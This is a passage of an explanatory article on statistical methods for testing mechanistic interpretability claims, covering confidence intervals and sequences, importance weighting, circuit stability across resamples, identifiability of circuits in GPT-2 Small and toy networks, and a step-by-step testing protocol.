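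The gap between methods also depends on p. With 128 units, affine replacement leads by 0.039 under mild swaps, but the two methods are indistinguishable under severe ones, where each score has a margin of error of 0.046. With 256 units, variance-based pruning leads by 0.006 under mild swaps and 0.130 under severe ones.

Asiaee certifies that a score is at least 0.90 when the lower end of the score's confidence interval reaches 0.90. All four entries for p = 0.1 pass, but no simplified network passes at p = 0.5.

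The paper calls affine replacement a "soft intervention", a name that refers to how Asiaee built the simplified network. Every method was given the same tests, and within each test the swap was hard for the selected units. The experiment therefore doesn't compare soft tests with hard ones, though readers could take the name to mean that it does.

The choice of metric also matters more under severe swaps. For one simplified network, Asiaee compared the share of matching answers with two measures of the distance between the outputs. Up to p = 0.2, all scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, and their intervals overlapped. At p = 0.5, the share of matching answers was 0.674, but a score based on the difference between the output probabilities was 0.578, and their intervals no longer overlapped. These metrics measure different things, so overlapping intervals show only that their values were close.

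### Similar recovery from different circuits

Asiaee also measured patching recovery in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Average recovery was 0.964 after restoring three heads that copy the answer, 0.959 after restoring a circuit of seven heads, and 0.972 after restoring 13 heads.

A researcher can conclude little from this about which circuit is right. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, late components can score highly because their clean values already reflect what earlier components computed, so the three copying heads may still depend on the other ten. Overwriting those ten heads in a clean run would test that dependence, although backup heads could hide it.

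More runs would not solve this problem. With 2,000 runs, the margin of error for each score was already about 0.005. A larger sample might show that 13 heads recover slightly more than three heads do, but not that the network uses all 13 as the circuit describes.

### How many runs are enough?

If a researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval for any score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

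√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true average. For a 95 per cent interval with a margin of 0.05:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689/0.005 ≈ 738.

This guarantee does not hold if a researcher checks the result after every ten runs and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to get a misleading result by luck. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however often the researcher checks. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n the share 6δ/(π²n²). With this version, the same margin of 0.05 requires 4,172 runs.

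A second version uses imaginary bets and needs far fewer runs when scores vary little. To test whether the true agreement rate could be 0.95, we start with a capital of 1 and bet that the rate is higher. After each run, we multiply the capital by 1 + λ(Y − 0.95), where λ is the size of the bet. If the rate is 0.95, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. We can reject 0.95 when the capital reaches 20. With λ = 0.5, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.025, so this takes 122 agreements in a row. In Asiaee's experiment, an unpruned network, which always agrees with itself, took 125 runs to certify at 0.95, slightly more than 122 because the bets started at zero and had to grow.

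The choice of interval can change a conclusion. At p = 0.5, Asiaee compared affine replacement and random pruning on the same images and swaps. Affine replacement was ahead by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 from the simpler sequence and 0.016 from betting, so only the betting interval excludes zero.

Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contained the true value, using 500 repetitions in each setting. In the main text, Asiaee reports rates of 0.930 to 1.000 for betting and describes them as always at or above the nominal level. This is correct, because the appendix shows that 0.930 comes from the 90 per cent intervals under repeated checking rather than the 95 per cent ones. Under the same conditions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 96.6 per cent of repetitions and the 99 per cent intervals in 99.2 per cent. The check covers only one simplified network.

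### Looking for failures without changing the claim

After finding a failure, a researcher will often want to test similar interventions, and a plain average of the results would then overrepresent them. Suppose 10 per cent of the interventions in Π are severe, and the simple model fails on 40 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 8.5 per cent, but if the researcher makes half of the tests severe, the plain average is 22.5 per cent.

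Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the sampling rule. Severe interventions get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the others get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.8 = 8.5 per cent again. To prevent very large weights, Asiaee draws a fixed share of the interventions from Π.

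The correction keeps the estimate unbiased but does not necessarily reduce the number of runs needed. Certifying one model's accuracy as below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary sampling and 118 when the sampler concentrated on earlier failures. For certifying another model's accuracy as above 0.90, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively. Each comparison had only five repetitions, and the failure-directed sampler was faster in three of the five for the first model.

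Searching through many components requires another correction. If a researcher measures all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small and reports the one with the largest effect, an ordinary 95 per cent interval is too narrow. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by 144. A fixed-sample margin of 0.05 for each head then requires 1,732 runs instead of 738.

### Variation that a narrow interval can hide

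A large number of runs can make an effect look more precise than it is if they cover few conditions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pools 1.62 million trials, but these come from only 90 ordered pairs of positions and six sets of labels. The paper therefore reports one interval for variation between trials and another for variation between positions, with a warning that the first does not show how much the rate varies between label sets. Its main comparison holds under both intervals. Similarly, 10,000 prompts from three sentence templates provide strong evidence about those templates but little about others.

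Wu, Tonin and Cevher identified a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, so an average over all the templates could describe a mixture of mechanisms. One circuit encouraged plural verbs on the prompt where they had found it, but patching it on another prompt encouraged singular verbs.

Circuits can also change when the templates stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of patching single edges in GPT-2 Small and found that they varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. They then used a faster approximation to find circuits in three models, repeating the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. On average, two circuits shared 56 per cent of the edges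 that appeared in either. Two 25-edge circuits with 18 edges in common would overlap by about the same amount.

Méloux and his colleagues found a higher overlap, 80 per cent, when they paraphrased the prompts. This may not conflict with the strong effect of templates. They compared circuits for whole datasets, which can hide differences between single prompts, and they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, where Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two nearly separate groups.

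When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard corrupted prompts with noise, the selected circuit also changed with the amount of noise. They recommend testing a range of intervention strengths and reporting how much circuits overlap across at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 80 per cent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. Neither kind of stability shows that the circuit is the only one that fits.

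### Perfect scores for incompatible explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the available tests single it out from its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for identifiability in a network small enough for them to list every circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

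One study found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as logic gates. It also tested two rival algorithms with interchange interventions. Both achieved perfect accuracy, with 159 different ways of matching their variables to units. A larger sample cannot separate explanations that all score perfectly on these tests.

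More varied interventions can sometimes distinguish between circuits that all pass the same test. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is "A or B". Suppose we test a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" then all give the right output on both inputs. If we instead set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit "B alone" predicts 0, which rules it out. The corresponding test on B rules out "A alone".

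The paper also proves that if at least one candidate explanation is exactly right on every test, adding tests can never increase the number of such candidates. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of intervention, but more than one candidate may remain, and in a large network researchers rarely know in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

Guaranteeing a result for every case instead of reporting an average doesn't solve the problem either. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that proves bounds on a network's output. For image-recognition networks, they certify that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's, whichever patch from a continuous set replaces the activations outside the circuit. This worst-case claim requires a stated set of patches but no probabilities. Yet in their toy example,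 a circuit with one component and another with two different components both match the network on every input.

### A protocol for testing a claim

These steps apply to any patching or steering result. The example is the claim that the activation at "cabinet" after layer 8 determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

1. **Name the claim.** State which prompts it covers, and whether it concerns what the activation can do or what it does in ordinary runs.
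2. **Choose tests that could each refute it.**
   - Hard: insert one saved singular vector into every prompt. The verb should always be "is". The invented figures used earlier fail this test.
   - Soft: add a quarter, half and all of the difference between the plural and singular vectors to singular prompts. The verb should be "are" by full strength.
   - Stochastic: replace the vector with one from a random prompt whose subject has the same number but is a different noun. The verb should stay the same.
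3. **Fix the distributions in advance.** Write down how to draw the prompts, sources and strengths, how to score the output, and when to stop. Choose the site on separate prompts. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) follows this practice by selecting layers on 128 calibration questions and testing them on 512 others. It also patches in both directions and requires each effect to have the expected sign and a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero.
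4. **Include controls.** Compare each edit with a random change of the same size, and repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, if the real network scores higher than all of them.
5. **Report results by strength and by subgroup.** Give the effect and its interval for each strength, template and direction of patching before any overall average. If several circuits or variables pass every test, list them all.
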